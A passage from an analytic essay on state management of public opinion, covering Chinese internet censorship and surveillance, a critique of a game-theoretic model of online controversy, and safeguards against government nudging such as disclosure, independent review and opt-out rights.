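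Ren Zhiqiang, a property developer, rejected this premise soon afterwards. The Independent Chinese PEN Center's *Ren Zhiqiang says media should work for the people not Party* records his argument that the media should serve the people because taxpayers fund it, and his question, "When does the people's government turn into the party's government?" The Express Tribune's *Chinese tycoon blasted for criticising media controls* quotes a further reply, that a board of directors manages a company but the company belongs to its shareholders. By this analogy, the public should choose the objective and the government may choose the policy to pursue it. The authorities deleted Ren's social media account that year. In 2020, after he published an essay criticising Xi, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison on corruption charges, according to The China Project's *Ren Zhiqiang called Xi Jinping a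 ‘clown’ and got 18 years* (2020).

A newer speech by Xi also makes the premise hard to accept. Xi says that the Party cannot hope to govern over the long term unless it meets the challenge of the internet (*Xi Jinping on China's internet governance*, translated by Jia and Liu, 2026). Staying in power is one of the Party's own interests, even if many citizens share it.

Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the internet regulator, adds a more practical argument. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article on governing the online environment, Zhuang (2026) notes that China has 1.125 billion internet users and that AI has made false content easier to produce and harder to recognise. According to Cowhig's (2026) translation, the authorities removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025. Fraud and rumours do real harm, but these totals cover all "illegal and undesirable" information,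 so they don't show how much was fraud and how much was dissent. Zhou Shuchun, another official voice, is less wary of disagreement, and calls the clash of different views undeniable progress in China Daily's *Navigating the new normal of public opinion society* (2026).

### A model in which silence always pays

*The Dynamics of Education Public Opinion Governance* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) models online controversies about education as an evolutionary game, not a Stackelberg one. The media, government, internet users and schools each have two options and gradually shift towards the one with the higher payoff.

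Sun and colleagues assume that the state's task is to maintain social order and encourage positive public discussion. In their model, the government gains from successful governance and fines, and loses from supervision costs and distorted reporting. The model includes no benefit to the government from learning from a justified complaint, and no penalty for silencing one.

The users' payoffs largely determine the result. The paper describes social acceptance and emotional fulfilment as benefits of speaking, but its payoff table gives silent users at least as large a benefit and assigns a cost only to those who speak. Silence therefore always has the higher payoff, and users are silent in all four outcomes that can be stable. Effective government supervision is also absent from all four, which does not fit well with the paper's conclusion that regulation is key. Sun and colleagues acknowledge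 that they did not test the model on real cases. They also suggest that stricter oversight may lead users to censor themselves, but the payoffs do not include this as a loss.

### What the government needs to know

How much a government has to know about individuals depends on the policy. To plan the vaccine campaign, the authority needs to know the average opinion and the strength of the response, but not the views of any named resident. If opinions range evenly from −1 to 1, an anonymous poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents will usually estimate the average to within 0.04. The epidemic contracts of Aurell and colleagues require each person's health history, and steering a population through its currently influential members requires constantly tracking who influences whom. A government should have to show that a less intrusive policy would do much worse before it collects such data.

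Even a mild nudge can show people that the government monitors what they do. Levine's *Qualms about Behavioral Economics* discusses British messages that did this by telling late taxpayers how many of their neighbours had already paid.

Monitoring in China goes much further. China Digital Times' *Netizen Voices* (2026) reports that universities, hospitals and government departments have bought systems to detect people who bypass internet controls. These systems can identify users, decrypt their traffic and keep logs for police investigations. According to official warnings, violations may also affect civil service exams and postgraduate admission.

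This kind of monitoring harms the people it catches and also spoils the data a leader needs. People who fear punishment express opinions they don't hold, so the government steers what people say without knowing what they think. Xi wants officials to use the internet both to understand people's views and to guide them, but punishing people for unwelcome views makes those views harder to discover.

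### Binding a government that voters can replace

A leader also needs people to believe its promises, even though the policy that is best at first may not be best later. This need seems to conflict with democracy, because voters can replace a government and its policies. But people also have little reason to believe the promises of a government that no court or voter can check, because nobody can stop it from breaking them.

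A law can reduce the conflict by setting out in advance when a policy will end. For example, it could fix a road charge for three years and then abolish it if traffic has not fallen by 5%. Drivers could plan around this rule, and abolishing the charge under its terms would keep the promise. But commitment is not always worth protecting. Residents in the vaccine campaign were better off when the authority broke its promise, so a law holding the authority to that promise would have served its target but left residents worse off.

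### Which safeguards would help?

Disclosure deals most directly with hidden influence, if people notice and understand it. Columbia Journalism Review explains that Spanish law bars influencers from using vague phrases such as "in collaboration with" and requires them to state clearly, and repeat throughout the message, that a post is an advertisement or paid. New York's "#NYCVotesPartner" would probably fail this standard. A government that uses a model should also publish its objective and weights, since people can't infer them from the policy. Disclosure does little against open pressure, which works even when everyone can see it.

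An independent reviewer could also examine the pressure. Naked Capitalism's *A Note on the Ethics of Nudges* (2016) proposes judging a nudge by its effects on people's wellbeing, autonomy and integrity. Easton's *Cass Sunstein's Bill of Rights for Nudging* (2018) describes five principles proposed by Sunstein, including that governments should not use nudges to trick people. For a policy based on a mean-field model, the reviewer should also be able to change the weights, look for bad equilibria and compare earlier forecasts with what happened. The leader should not be able to dismiss the reviewer, since the review would then offer little protection.

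Competition makes it harder for any one leader to control opinion, but Chu and colleagues showed that it doesn't always benefit followers. Suppose a second group in the vaccine example wants an average opinion of −1 and has the same influence and costs as the authority. If both anticipate the residents' response, they send messages of about 4.2 and −4.2, and the average stays at 0. But a resident with a leaning of 0 now bears a cost of 8.7, compared with 1.25 when only the authority campaigned. Each rival also does worse than if both had stayed silent. Limits on campaign spending would help everyone in this example. However, the model leaves out real rivals' ability to expose each other's false claims, which may be the best reason to protect rival leaders.

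The right to opt out only partly protects people who influence one another. Suppose one resident with a leaning of 0 blocks the authority's messages while everyone else still receives them. That resident's cost falls from 1.25 to about 0.13, but their opinion still moves to 0.25, half as far as before, because they want to agree with neighbours whom the campaign has moved. The right also needs limits where opting out harms others. People can reasonably claim a right to ignore a government's advice about contacts during an epidemic, but not a right to visit a hospital ward while infectious.
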